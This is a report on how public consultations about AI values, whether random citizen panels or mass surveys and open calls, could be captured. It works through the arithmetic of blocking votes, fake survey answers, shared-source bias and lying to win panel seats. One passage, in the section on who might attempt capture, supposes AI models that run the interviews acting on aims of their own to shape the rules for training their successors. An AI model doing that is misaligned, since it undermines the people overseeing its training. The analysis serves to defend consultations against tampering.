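# Small random panels or mass public input: which is easier to capture when people are asked what values an AI should have

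## How the public is asked what values an AI should have

Value elicitation is the practice of asking people how an AI system should behave, so that their answers can guide its training or its rules. AI developers, governments, universities and non-profit groups do this in two broad ways. One is to convene a panel of roughly 12 to 200 people, drawn by lot, who learn about a question, discuss it and make recommendations. The other is to gather mass input, which means short answers, votes or comments from many people who do not meet. Either way, the answers may shape products and laws in which companies, governments and campaigners have a large stake, and some of them would tamper with the answers to get the result they want.

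### Why developers ask

The developers of a language model have to decide how it responds when people ask for a partisan essay, a sexual story or a verdict on a conspiracy theory. Users disagree about the right response, and no technical test can determine which is right. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of decision-makers currently settle most such questions centrally. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, writes in *Collective alignment* (2025) that it consults the public because no one person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everybody.

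*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines whether the reasons for asking the public hold up. Some are instrumental, meaning that public input may produce better rules. People may know better than experts what is good for them, and a crowd may judge more reliably than its members do individually. The claim about crowds rests on Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If each voter is right 55% of the time and votes independently, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9%. Steingrüber and Baum warn that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, and that experts could vote among themselves and claim the same benefit. Independence also matters for tampering, because if one briefing or chatbot has swayed everybody, a thousand answers may carry little more information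 than one.

Steingrüber and Baum's other reasons for asking the public do not depend on results. Reasonable people disagree about right and wrong, so a developer cannot prove that its rules are correct, and imposing unproven rules on people who had no say may be wrong in itself. Giving them a say would justify the rules politically when they cannot be justified theoretically. Steingrüber and Baum find this argument promising but unfinished. It works only if a model's built-in rules can coerce its users and a public process would make that coercion legitimate. They favour some mix of expert judgment and public input.

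Developers also have a reputational reason to ask the public. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record*, a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans published by the maker of the chatbot Claude (Anthropic, 2026), found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts. A company that few people trust gains something by showing that it asked the public, whatever it then does with the answers.

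### What an answer can change

Developers can include the public's answers in a constitution, a written set of principles they use in training to shape how a model behaves. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* mentions that Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project have tried this with about 1,000 people.

They can also change a behaviour specification, a longer document that sets out how a model should act in many kinds of situation. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI's staff use it as a common framework for training and evaluation, and that outsiders can read and criticise it.

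The answers can instead become preference data. People see several responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce more responses like those. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces the Community Alignment dataset, which holds 233,319 such comparisons from people in five countries. Nobody can read through a dataset of that size as they could a page of principles, so a slant in it is harder to spot.

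Bachmann and colleagues want public input to extend to which data developers collect, what objective they train for, and whether anyone should build a given system.

### A panel from invitation to recommendation

A panel differs from an ordinary consultation because its members are chosen by lot, a method called sortition. The best-known form of sortition is the citizens' assembly. The OECD had counted almost 600 of these assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, an organisation that argues for using them to govern AI.

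A citizens' assembly on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it step by step. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, was the commissioner, the body that orders and pays for a process and receives its result. A foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, shared the cost. The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Each recipient got a letter with a short questionnaire about AI, which also asked whether they would spend four days discussing the subject. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing and available. They formed the pool, the group of volunteers from which organisers draw the panel.

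The organisers then held a lottery among the volunteers, weighted so that the final group would be close to the region's population in age, sex and education, and also balanced in political leaning. When someone dropped out, they drew a replacement by the same rule. Forty people took part, one for every 175 letters.

On the first day the forty members heard a professor from the EPFL AI Center explain how AI works, and met two members of the national parliament. More expert hearings followed on the second day. After that the members worked mostly in small groups, with facilitators who guided the discussion (on some online platforms a program does this). They named eight clusters of issues and cut them to five. They then drafted proposals and settled disputes by vote, while someone edited the text on a large screen that everyone could see. The twenty proposals include a federal office for AI,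 a label for work made by humans and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. No authority had promised to act on them. The EPFL AI Center offers them as a basis for further academic and political discussion.

A panel in Snohomish County, Washington State, got closer to a decision. Over three weekends in spring 2026, residents considered how their county government should use AI, if at all, and approved 35 of more than 50 draft recommendations. *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), from the local radio station KNKX, quotes councilmembers as willing to consider adopting the recommendations into law. KNKX counts 29 panel members, while New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives 40. Like the Swiss panel, this one dealt with public policy, not with how a particular chatbot should answer its users.

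### Mass input and its three forms

An open call lets anyone take part, with no sampling. The United Nations used one to collect 1,532 written submissions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Anthropic's call was far larger, though it went only to people with a Claude account. For one week in December 2025, the company invited all of them to be interviewed by a version of Claude about their hopes and fears. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries accepted. Claude also sorted the transcripts into categories. Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, and it planned a follow-up study of users' wellbeing. It also concedes that the participants were active users who already found the product worth using.

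To hear from people who do not use AI, a developer can buy an opt-in survey. A survey firm keeps a list of people who have signed up to answer questions, usually for pay, and invites some of them. For the *Anthropic Public Record*, the firm YouGov filled quotas for age, gender, education and race in each state, and analysts then weighted the 51,993 responses so that answers from under-represented groups counted for more. Quotas and weights correct the proportions of the groups that the firm measures, but people who sign up for surveys may still think differently from people in the same groups who never would. Anthropic treats the result as a baseline for later waves of the survey and presents it alongside its own policy proposals.

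A probability sample is drawn from a list that covers the population, such as postal addresses, so that each person's chance of selection is known. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports a survey of attitudes to AI that used such a sample, with 1,320 American adults. The organisers of the Swiss mailing also knew everyone's chance of getting a letter, but only about one in ten people replied, and the topic may have put off those who felt they knew too little. Still, only people who were drawn could take part, which makes it harder for anyone to pack the sample.

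### Exercises that fall between the two

Panels are expensive. The Collective Intelligence Project estimates that an in-person deliberative poll costs $1–2 million and a global assembly more than $10 million. In a deliberative poll, several hundred people receive briefings and talk before they answer. Organisers have built hybrids to get some of the depth for less money.

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran an online forum for six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, on how AI agents should act for their users. The 503 participants, in the United States and India, read briefing materials vetted by outside academics and civil-society groups, questioned experts and talked in small groups, according to the lab's *People Shaping AI*. In Meta's earlier forums on the same platform, people met in video rooms of 8 to 12 with an AI moderator, according to Democracy Technologies.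 The participants learned and deliberated as a panel does, but there were far more of them, and they answered a survey instead of writing a text together. They accepted agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical and financial ones unless the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists these findings and expresses hope for more collaboration, but does not commit the company to any particular change.

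The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues lean further towards mass input. The project runs them with Remesh and with Prolific, which supplies paid research participants. It held six rounds in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. According to *Democracy and AI*, the project's review of the year, Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test assumptions and plan evaluations. This is the organiser's own account, and it does not trace any single decision to a participant's answer. *Global Dialogues* explains that the project also accepts questions from partners, including AI companies.

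OpenAI's consultation on the Model Spec is the best-documented case of public answers being turned into rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time, and disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and, separately, an automated procedure turned these disagreements into proposed amendments. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others, and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Participants had never read the Spec, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.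 OpenAI published the data for others to use.

In all these cases somebody other than the people consulted had the last word.

### What counts as capture

Capture happens when an interested party deliberately bends a public process to its own advantage and against the public's interest. The term comes from the study of regulation, where it describes an agency that ends up serving the industry it oversees. Capture involves the public, an office holder who is supposed to act for the public, and a faction that gets the office holder to act for the faction instead.

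Panel members are office holders for a few days, as are the people who brief and guide them. In mass input, the office holders are the people who write the questions, count the answers and interpret them, while respondents speak only for themselves. A faction can therefore distort mass input without influencing any office holder, in a way that is hardly possible on a panel. It can impersonate the public by sending in responses under invented or borrowed names, or by having an AI program pose as a person and fill in a survey.

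Many things besides capture can change or distort a result, including honest persuasion, and the Swiss panel shows how similar persuasion and capture can look. Its members became more favourable to AI over the course of the panel. A professor from the commissioning institution gave the opening lecture, and the members proposed lasting research funding, naming EPFL as an example of a recipient. This could raise suspicion, but the organisers published all of it, and nothing in the published record points to an attempt to manipulate the outcome. People who learn about a technology may also have good reasons to view it more favourably. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which is only partly reassuring, because people convinced by a slanted lecture would struggle to notice the slant.

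Sampling error happens by chance. If a population splits evenly on a question, a random sample of 40 people will land within about 15 percentage points of that split 95% of the time, and a random sample of 1,320 will land within about 3. The small canton of Jura got a fifth of the seats on the Swiss panel, and the report attributes such imbalances to chance and a few refusals.

Bad design can distort the results of a consultation without anyone intending it. OpenAI admits that its participants judged responses in isolation, so they could approve of erotica without having to think about children's safety. That may well have skewed their answers. Such a flaw becomes capture when someone who benefits from it notices it and keeps it in place for that reason. Outsiders can rarely see intent, so they have to look for evidence of it, such as a hidden payment or a rule that changes halfway through.

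### Who might try, and what they would want

The political theorist Landemore (2026) argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* for a citizens' assembly independent of both the leading AI labs and national governments. These are two obvious groups that might try to capture such an assembly, but there are others.

Companies that build on AI models or compete with them can gain or lose business from a rule on medical advice or copyrighted text. States care how a chatbot used by millions describes their borders, leaders and wars. Political and religious movements may have less money but many committed members, who are especially useful in an open call. It is capture if the organisers invent a few thousand more members, but not if real members answer sincerely and under their own names, however lopsided the total becomes.

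The developer often commissions the public consultation itself, so it can influence the result without having to interfere from outside. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback it got, and a developer that wanted a convenient answer could choose prompts likely to produce it.

AI systems are the newest actors that might capture the process. Models already interview participants, moderate their discussions and sort what they said. If a model came to have aims of its own, it would have a stake in the rules for training its successors, and it would be working inside the process used to write them.

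Any of these attackers might want to steer the panel or survey into endorsing a particular rule. This is the hardest aim to achieve, because enough people have to agree to one specific thing. Blocking agreement is easier, and it is enough for a company that is content with the present rules. If a panel must reach a large majority, a minority of its members can block agreement.

An attacker may also want to discredit the process so that nobody acts on any result it produces. This plan can succeed even if the attacker is caught. If a faction floods a consultation with fake comments and then lets journalists find them, the commissioner has a reason to throw out the genuine comments too.

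## How many people an attacker must reach

To steer or block a public consultation, an attacker needs enough people to vote or answer the attacker's way. A few formulas give rough estimates of how many. They show that having many participants makes some attacks much harder but does nothing against others.

### Chance error

The typical size of a random sample's chance error, called the standard error, is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the share of the population who hold a view and n is the number of people in the sample. For an evenly divided population, it is 5 percentage points with 100 people and 1.6 points with 1,000. About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the true share. Because of the square root, halving the error requires four times as many people.

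A hundred people drawn by lot represent a country about as well as they represent a city, because the formula does not include the size of the population. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, proved something similar for panels that divide a budget between projects, which must grow with the inverse square of the error that organisers will tolerate but not with the population. If accuracy is the only concern, a developer with a billion users needs no larger a panel than a county does.

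Chance error also makes tampering with a small panel harder to detect. If three members of a 100-person panel sell their votes, the result shifts by 3 points, which random selection alone could easily cause. In a survey of 10,000 people, a 3-point shift is six times the standard error, and a second survey of the same size, free of tampering, would reveal it.

### Seats on a panel

An attacker can stop a panel from recommending something by controlling enough members to block it under the panel's voting rule. The smallest such number, the blocking share, is the number of members minus the votes a recommendation needs, plus one. A panel of 25 with a four-fifths rule needs 20 votes to pass anything, so 6 members can block a recommendation.

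If a faction makes up 10% of the pool, each seat goes to the faction with probability 0.1. The chance that it gets exactly k of n seats is the number of ways to pick k seats out of n, times 0.1^k × 0.9^(n−k). Adding up these chances for every k from the number of seats needed to block up to n gives the chance that the faction can block.

| Voting rule | Blocking share, panel of 25 | Chance for a 10% faction | Blocking share, panel of 100 | Chance for a 10% faction |
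|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 13 | 1 in 6 million | 50 | practically zero |
| Four-fifths | 6 | 3.3% | 21 | 0.08% |
| Unanimity | 1 | 93% | 1 | over 99.99% |

The same calculation applies to bribery if each member has an independent 10% chance of accepting an offer. An attacker who approaches all 25 members gets the six needed to block about one time in thirty. With 100 members, the attacker gets the 21 needed less than one time in a thousand.

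Forcing a recommendation through takes more seats than blocking one, except under majority rule, where the two numbers are about equal. Stricter voting rules increase the number of seats an attacker needs to force a recommendation through and reduce the number needed to block one. Under a four-fifths rule, forcing one through takes 20 of 25 seats.

A larger panel reflects the pool more closely, even if someone has packed the pool. Adding seats therefore protects against a faction only while its share of the pool is below the share of seats it needs. A faction with 20% of the pool can block a four-fifths vote 38% of the time on a panel of 25 and 44% of the time on a panel of 100. At 30% of the pool, the figures are 81% and 98%.

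Engineers face the same problem when randomly chosen committees of computers run a shared ledger. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) assumes that an attacker controls a quarter of the machines. To keep the risk of a captured committee below about one in a million, designers need more than 600 machines on each committee if a third of them can break it, but only 80 if it takes half. Where panel organisers can choose the voting rule, changing it may do more to prevent blocking than adding members.

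American criminal juries decide unanimously, so social scientists have studied the one-seat block for decades. In *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, filed with the US Supreme Court in a case about jury size, Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 10% minority gets at least one seat on 72% of 12-person juries and 47% of six-person juries. They also cite a study of 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, that can be used to check this kind of arithmetic. Hispanic people made up 8.1% of the candidates, so a lottery would have left them off 36% of the 12-person juries and 60% of the six-person ones. The actual figures were close, at 40% and 66%, even though lawyers had removed some candidates. The fit was worse for Black people, who made up a quarter of the candidates but were missing from 28% of the six-person juries, compared with the 18% expected from a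 lottery.

A single seat may be too few in practice, whatever the rule. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, which Calabresi and colleagues describe, two people resisted a majority much better than one person did, and the size of the majority made little difference. In the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Ballew v. Georgia*, Justice Blackmun cites figures showing that a view held by 10% of the community gets at least two seats on 34% of 12-person juries but on only 11% of six-person juries. Under unanimity, sincere dissenters probably need closer to two seats than one to block a decision, though someone paid to hold out may not need an ally.

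All of this assumes an idealised lottery. A real pool can be so small that the faction has too few members. For example, 10% of the 177 volunteers for the Swiss assembly is about 18 people, who could not fill 21 seats. Other departures from the ideal can help the attacker. Organisers require the panel to meet quotas for characteristics such as age and sex, and de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out in *Maximally Random Sortition* that widely used selection programs choose between only a few of the panels that would meet them. Some volunteers then tend to be selected together or not at all. If those volunteers belong to the same faction, its chance of a block is higher than in the table.

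The pool also differs from the population. According to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), typically only 2–5% of the people organisers contact are willing to serve. If a faction's supporters accept three times as often as everyone else, they need to be only 3.6% of the population to make up 10% of the pool.

### False answers in a survey

An open call has no fixed number of seats, so an attacker can add answers. To reverse a lead, the attacker must add more false answers than the gap between the two sides, which is d·n if one side leads by a fraction d among n real respondents. When 1,000 people split 52% to 48% between two rules for a chatbot, 41 false answers put the losing rule ahead. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, calculated that 10 to 52 false answers would have changed the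 leader in seven American election polls averaging 1,599 people.

Adding false answers shifts a percentage less than changing the same number of real ones, because each false answer also increases the total. If n real people respond and a share p of them favour one side, that side has pn + x answers out of n + x after x false answers. Raising its share by Δ therefore takes nΔ/(1−p−Δ) false answers, which is the number of real respondents multiplied by the desired shift, then divided by the share that will still be on the other side afterwards. For example, raising a figure from 50% to 55% among 1,000 real respondents takes about 111 false answers, whereas an attacker who could change real respondents' minds would need to change only 50.

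The number of false answers an attacker needs rises in proportion to the number of real ones. Anthropic's chatbot interviewed 80,508 people, and the same 5-point shift in their answers would have taken about 8,900 false participants. That is a real obstacle if creating each one takes the attacker some work, but much less of one if a program can produce thousands.

Opt-in surveys often stop at a target number of answers, so each false answer replaces a real one. To raise an option's share from p to p + Δ, the attacker must then supply Δ/(1−p) of the sample, or 100 answers out of 1,000 for the shift from 50% to 55%. If the survey firm picks people at random from its list, the attacker must control about a tenth of the list's active accounts to fill a tenth of the sample. On a list of 200,000 active accounts, that is about 20,000, although only 100 of them end up in the survey.

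Weighting can increase the effect of false answers. If a group makes up 10% of the population but only 20 of 1,000 respondents, analysts count each of its answers about five times. An attacker who adds 20 false members of this group then controls half of its answers and, if opinion is evenly divided, can move the overall result by up to 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point without weights. The damage is limited because the group never counts for more than 10% of the result.

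An attacker can add answers to an open call, but cannot add answers to a probability sample or seats to a panel. Reversing a 2-point lead among 1,000 respondents in an open call takes 21 extra answers, and one person may be able to submit them all. Blocking a four-fifths vote on a panel of 100 also takes 21 members, but they are real people whom the attacker did not choose and would have to influence.

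### A channel that reaches everybody

So far the attacker has had to win each vote or answer separately. But a single channel, such as a shared briefing, a facilitator or a chatbot, can influence many participants. This common-source influence makes their answers vary together, so each additional answer adds less information.

Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise, as Zins and Burgard define it in *Considering interviewer and design effects when planning sample sizes*. It equals n/(1+(n−1)ρ), where n is the number of participants and ρ is the correlation between any two participants' answers, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. The loss is large because every pair of participants shares some of the same error, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of n.

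At a correlation of only 0.02, 1,000 people count as about 48 and 100 people as about 34, so recruiting ten times as many participants raises the effective size by only 14. The effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 50, however many people take part. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same formula for committees and calculates that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members count as about ten.

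Correlations of this size occur without bad intent. *The anchoring method*, an article on how interviewers affect survey answers, cites nine telephone surveys in which the average correlation between answers given to the same interviewer ranged from 0.002 to 0.02. This did limited harm because each interviewer spoke to a few dozen people and the interviewers' quirks partly cancelled out. When one chatbot conducts every interview, there are no other interviewers to offset its quirks. If the correlation between answers given to Anthropic's interviewer had been only 0.002, the lowest average in those surveys, its 80,508 interviews would carry about as much information as 500 independent ones.

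Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, models each voter as copying a shared source, the "opinion leader", with probability π and otherwise relying on private judgment. If the source is exactly as likely to be right as the voters are, the correlation between two votes is π². A correlation of 0.02 therefore corresponds to voters following the source about one time in seven.

A wrong source that sways a small share of voters can be enough to undo Condorcet's theorem. Suppose 55% of voters would be right by themselves, so the right answer leads by 10 points. If a fraction π of all voters follow the wrong source instead, the lead among the rest shrinks to 0.10 × (1−π), and the wrong side wins once π exceeds 0.10/1.10, or one in eleven. Karge uses the general form of this threshold, d/(1+d), where d is the original lead, as the limit below which adding voters still guarantees a correct majority.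 Above it, if the source is wrong, adding voters makes the wrong result more certain. Questions about values may have no correct answer, but the same formula gives the share of people an attacker must get to follow a briefing to overturn the lead that would have existed without it.

The formula for effective sample size still overstates the consultation's accuracy, because it treats the source's lean as random, as likely to go one way as the other. A deliberate push goes one way, so it creates a bias that increasing n does not reduce. Dividing p(1−p) by the square of the bias gives the size of a random sample that would have the same average error from chance alone. For an evenly divided population and a push of 5 percentage points, that size is 100, so a million answers with that push in them are, on average, no closer to the truth than 100 honest answers from a random sample.

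*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) measured such a loss in real data by comparing survey estimates with official records. A Facebook survey that collected about 250,000 responses a week overstated the share of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points. A poll of about 1,000 people, recruited from a random sample of postal addresses, was off by 4 points. At its worst, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people, although its margin of error was very small. The bias came from who answered rather than from persuasion, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

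The Facebook survey's designers replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that no single number can measure a survey's value. They put their survey's effective sample size in the thousands or tens of thousands a week when it is used to decide where to send resources. A bias that is the same everywhere cancels out when analysts compare one place with another. So a slanted briefing might make a consultation's estimate of how many people want a rule badly wrong, but leave the difference between two countries roughly right. A developer choosing one rule for everybody usually needs to know how many people want it.

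A larger group is harder to corrupt when an attacker has to corrupt its members one by one. Neither size nor random selection protects against corruption of a source that all the members share, such as the expert who briefs a panel. If there is a 10% chance that the expert has secretly taken an interested party's money, that chance is the same whether the panel has 25 members or 1,000, and whether or not they were drawn by lot.

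### Members who persuade each other, and attackers who choose

The seat calculations assume that panel members vote without talking to each other, but panels are meant for discussion. *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) recorded who said what to whom at a nationally representative deliberation. Well-justified arguments between members who engaged each other directly consistently predicted changes of opinion. A planted member who argues well can therefore gain an attacker several votes, though an honest member can win some back in the same way. *Deliberative Distortions* finds that whether discussion makes a group more uniform or more extreme depends partly on how organisers design it.

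The formula can be used to evaluate seating. Suppose that 500 people talk in separate groups of ten, and that discussion creates a correlation of 0.1 within each group but none between groups. Each person's answers are then correlated with those of nine others instead of 499, and the 500 count as about 263 independent people. If one shared source created the same correlation among all 500, they would count as about 10. Small groups limit how far members' influence on each other spreads, as long as the groups do not all hear the same slanted speaker.

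Attackers also choose their targets, whereas the table assumes that the faction's seats come from a blind draw. Once the names are known, an attacker can count the members who already oppose a recommendation and approach only those who are wavering. Under a four-fifths rule, if 4 members of a 25-person panel are opposed, the attacker needs 2 more to block the recommendation. If 16 members of a 100-person panel are opposed, the attacker needs 5 more. The attacker could not have identified those 5 people among the country's population before the draw.

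## Who gets onto a panel

Panel organisers usually hold two lotteries, as the Swiss ones did. They use the first to choose a few thousand people to invite, and the second to draw the panel from those who accept, under quotas for age, sex, region and other traits. An outsider can hardly interfere with the first lottery, but an interested party can try to influence whether people accept the invitation and what they write on the form.

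### How many people accept

Most people invited to join a panel refuse. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) found a median acceptance rate of 4% across 343 cases in an OECD database, with nine in ten cases below 11%. The rate was 2.5% for the Swiss AI panel, 3% for an assembly in Belgium, 7.5% and 10% for two in Ireland, 17.5% for one in Bologna and 44% for one in Georgia.

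These rates are only roughly comparable, because organisers count different things as acceptance. The organisers of a 2017 British assembly on Brexit contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 were interested in principle and 1,155 later agreed to enter the pool. The acceptance rate was therefore 55% or 23%, depending on which group is counted.

### Why quotas make chances unequal

The people who accept an invitation to join a panel seldom resemble the population. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, imagine a panel of 100 on climate change, drawn from a pool of 1,000 volunteers. If 18% of the population but only 5% of the pool is not very concerned about the climate, a simple lottery would seat about five unconcerned people. To seat 18, the organisers have to give each of the 50 unconcerned volunteers a 36% chance of selection and each of the other 950 a chance of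 less than 9%.

A volunteer's chance of getting a seat is the number of seats set aside for a group divided by the number of volunteers who say they belong to it, so volunteers can improve their chances by claiming a trait that is scarce in the pool. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on a real pool. A panel of ten has two seats for people who are less concerned about the climate, but only 4 of the 100 volunteers fit that description. A concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for eight seats and has an 8% chance. If she says she is less concerned, she competes with four others for two seats and has a 40% chance. No selection rule can remove this incentive completely, because some people's chances must be higher than others' as long as groups volunteer at different rates and the panel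 has to match the population.

### A lie about two traits

Lying about one's traits can raise the chance of selection far more when there is more than one quota. Organisers usually set a separate quota for each trait, because there are too many combinations to give each its own. Spada and Peixoto calculate that four traits with five categories each, together with sex, make 1,250 combinations. The pool may therefore contain nobody with a combination that the quotas favour, and a volunteer could falsely claim to have it.

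Suppose the organisers of a ten-person panel on how chatbots should behave want five graduates and five non-graduates, and also five people who are enthusiastic about AI and five who are wary of it. Of the 200 volunteers, 160 are enthusiastic graduates, 20 are wary graduates, 20 are enthusiastic non-graduates and none are wary non-graduates.

The panel can meet both quotas only if it has as many enthusiastic graduates as wary non-graduates. The pool has no wary non-graduates, so none of the 160 enthusiastic graduates can get a seat. The organisers must take five people from each of the two small groups, whose members each have a 25% chance of being selected.

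Now one enthusiastic graduate falsely claims to be a wary non-graduate. One of the other 159 enthusiastic graduates can have a seat, but only if she has one too. Their chances are therefore highest, at 1 in 159 each, when she is on every panel the organisers might draw. A rule that makes the lowest chances as high as possible guarantees her a seat.

Flanigan and colleagues used the same construction in their proofs. It has some basis in practice, because in all eight real pools they examined, nobody had the scarcest value of every trait.

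They also define three measures of manipulability, and the example illustrates each one. Internal manipulability is how much liars can raise the chance that one of their own is selected, which here goes from 0 to 100%. External manipulability is how much they can lower someone else's chance, and here each member of the two small groups drops from 25% to 20%. Composition manipulability is how many seats, on average, they can gain for a group. In the example, the panel now has six enthusiasts, although the organisers' records show five.

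Four liars would be even more effective. All four would get seats, along with four honest enthusiastic graduates and one person from each small group. Nine of the ten members would then be enthusiasts, enough to pass any proposal if the panel required a four-fifths majority, yet the records would still show an even split.

### What the selection rules do about it

Organisers use a computer program to find panels that meet the quotas, and the program's selection rule determines how it divides the chances of a seat among the volunteers. The table shows the single liar's chance under five rules, for the pool of 200 and for larger pools with the same proportions.

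| Rule | What it optimises | Pool of 200 | Pool of 2,000 | Pool of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | Makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nash | Maximises the product of all the chances | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Minimax | Makes the highest chance as low as possible | 24% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Goldilocks | Keeps the highest and lowest chances close to the average | 63% | 20% | 6% |
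| Maxentropy | Makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely | 94% | 51% | 9% |

Many organisers use Leximin because it protects the volunteers who are least likely to be selected. But neither Leximin nor Nash does much to limit high chances of selection. Flanigan and colleagues proved that under either rule, however large the pool, a volunteer can in some cases go from no chance of selection to certain selection by telling one lie.

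Minimax limits the highest chances of selection, but it disadvantages other volunteers. In each of the eight real pools, a closely related rule left at least one volunteer with no chance of being drawn, and anyone in that position has good reason to call the lottery unfair.

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, proposed Goldilocks as a compromise. It minimises the sum of two ratios, the highest chance of selection divided by the average and the average divided by the lowest. On seven of nine real pools, both the highest and the lowest chance came within 10% of the best that any rule could achieve. If a fixed share of the pool lies, the most that any one liar can gain under Goldilocks shrinks with the square root of the pool's size, whereas under Leximin and Nash it need not shrink at all. This guarantee requires that every combination of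 traits in the honest pool has many volunteers and that everyone in that pool could be on some panel. The example does not meet the second condition. In four of the nine pools, the quotas were so tight that somebody was certain of a seat under any rule.

De Azevedo and Gölz's rule, Maxentropy, is the easiest to explain. In effect, the program draws names blindly, checks whether they meet the quotas and starts again until they do. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that, under assumptions like those of Flanigan and colleagues, a liar's possible gain shrinks as fast as it can under any rule as the pool grows, but it can start very high, as the table shows. Most of the real pools in these studies have a few hundred people, and recruiting a pool of 20,000 at a 4% acceptance rate would take half a million invitations.

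Maxentropy is also somewhat less fair than Leximin. Across 47 real pools, the volunteer least likely to be selected typically had a 0.8% chance, compared with 5.2% under Leximin. For 8 of 86 pools, all with many quotas, the program failed to find a panel within 20 minutes.

Little is known about how often people lie to get onto a panel. Organisers told Baharav and Flanigan that some people misreport traits, usually by claiming to belong to a more marginalised group, and that they seem to act alone. A lone liar gains one seat, which seldom decides a vote. Lying can also backfire. In two of the eight real pools, claiming the scarcest value of every trait would have lowered the chances of nearly everyone who tried it. Still, more people will have a reason to lie, and to coordinate, if panels begin to settle questions worth billions to AI companies.

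Organisers can reduce the temptation by recruiting a larger pool or by dropping quotas on the traits on which volunteers differ most from the population. Flanigan and colleagues expect that even doubling the usual pool would help a lot under a suitable selection rule. Dropping a quota, however, leaves the panel with the pool's imbalance on that trait.

### Campaigns and refusals

No selection rule can correct a pool that differs from the population in ways the organisers did not ask about. A movement cannot choose who is invited, but it can urge its supporters to accept if they are. How much this achieves depends on how many other people refuse. Suppose 5% of the population supports the movement and every invited supporter accepts. If 4% of everyone else accepts, supporters make up 57% of the pool. If 44% of everyone else accepts, as in Georgia, supporters make up 11%. No real campaign would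 persuade every supporter, but even if only half accepted, they would make up 40% of the pool in the first case. Raising the general acceptance rate therefore reduces the movement's share of the pool, which refining the second lottery cannot do.

Quotas for age or region do little against such a campaign if the movement has supporters of all ages in every region. A quota for opinions about AI would limit the movement's seats if supporters reported their opinions honestly. Telling them to pose as opponents of the campaign would count as capture.

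The pool can be skewed even if nobody campaigns to skew it. Spada and Peixoto list reasons for refusing to join a panel, drawn from a 2017 study by Jacquet. People cite scheduling conflicts, a dislike of public meetings, doubts about their own political competence, alienation from politics, and a belief that panels change nothing. Some of these reasons probably correlate with opinions about AI. If people who distrust AI companies expect a company's panel to be pointless, they will refuse more often, and the company will get a friendlier panel without tampering.

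Surveys can partly correct such differences by weighting responses, but a panel can hardly do the same because its members expect their votes to count equally. Spada and Peixoto point out that compulsory service might not solve the problem either, because American juries are compulsory and still tend to be whiter, older and more educated than the population. Better pay would probably persuade more people to accept, though nobody knows what new biases it would introduce.

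### Dropouts and replacements

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) compared dropout rates in 25 American and Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often. Organisers often set quotas for these same groups.

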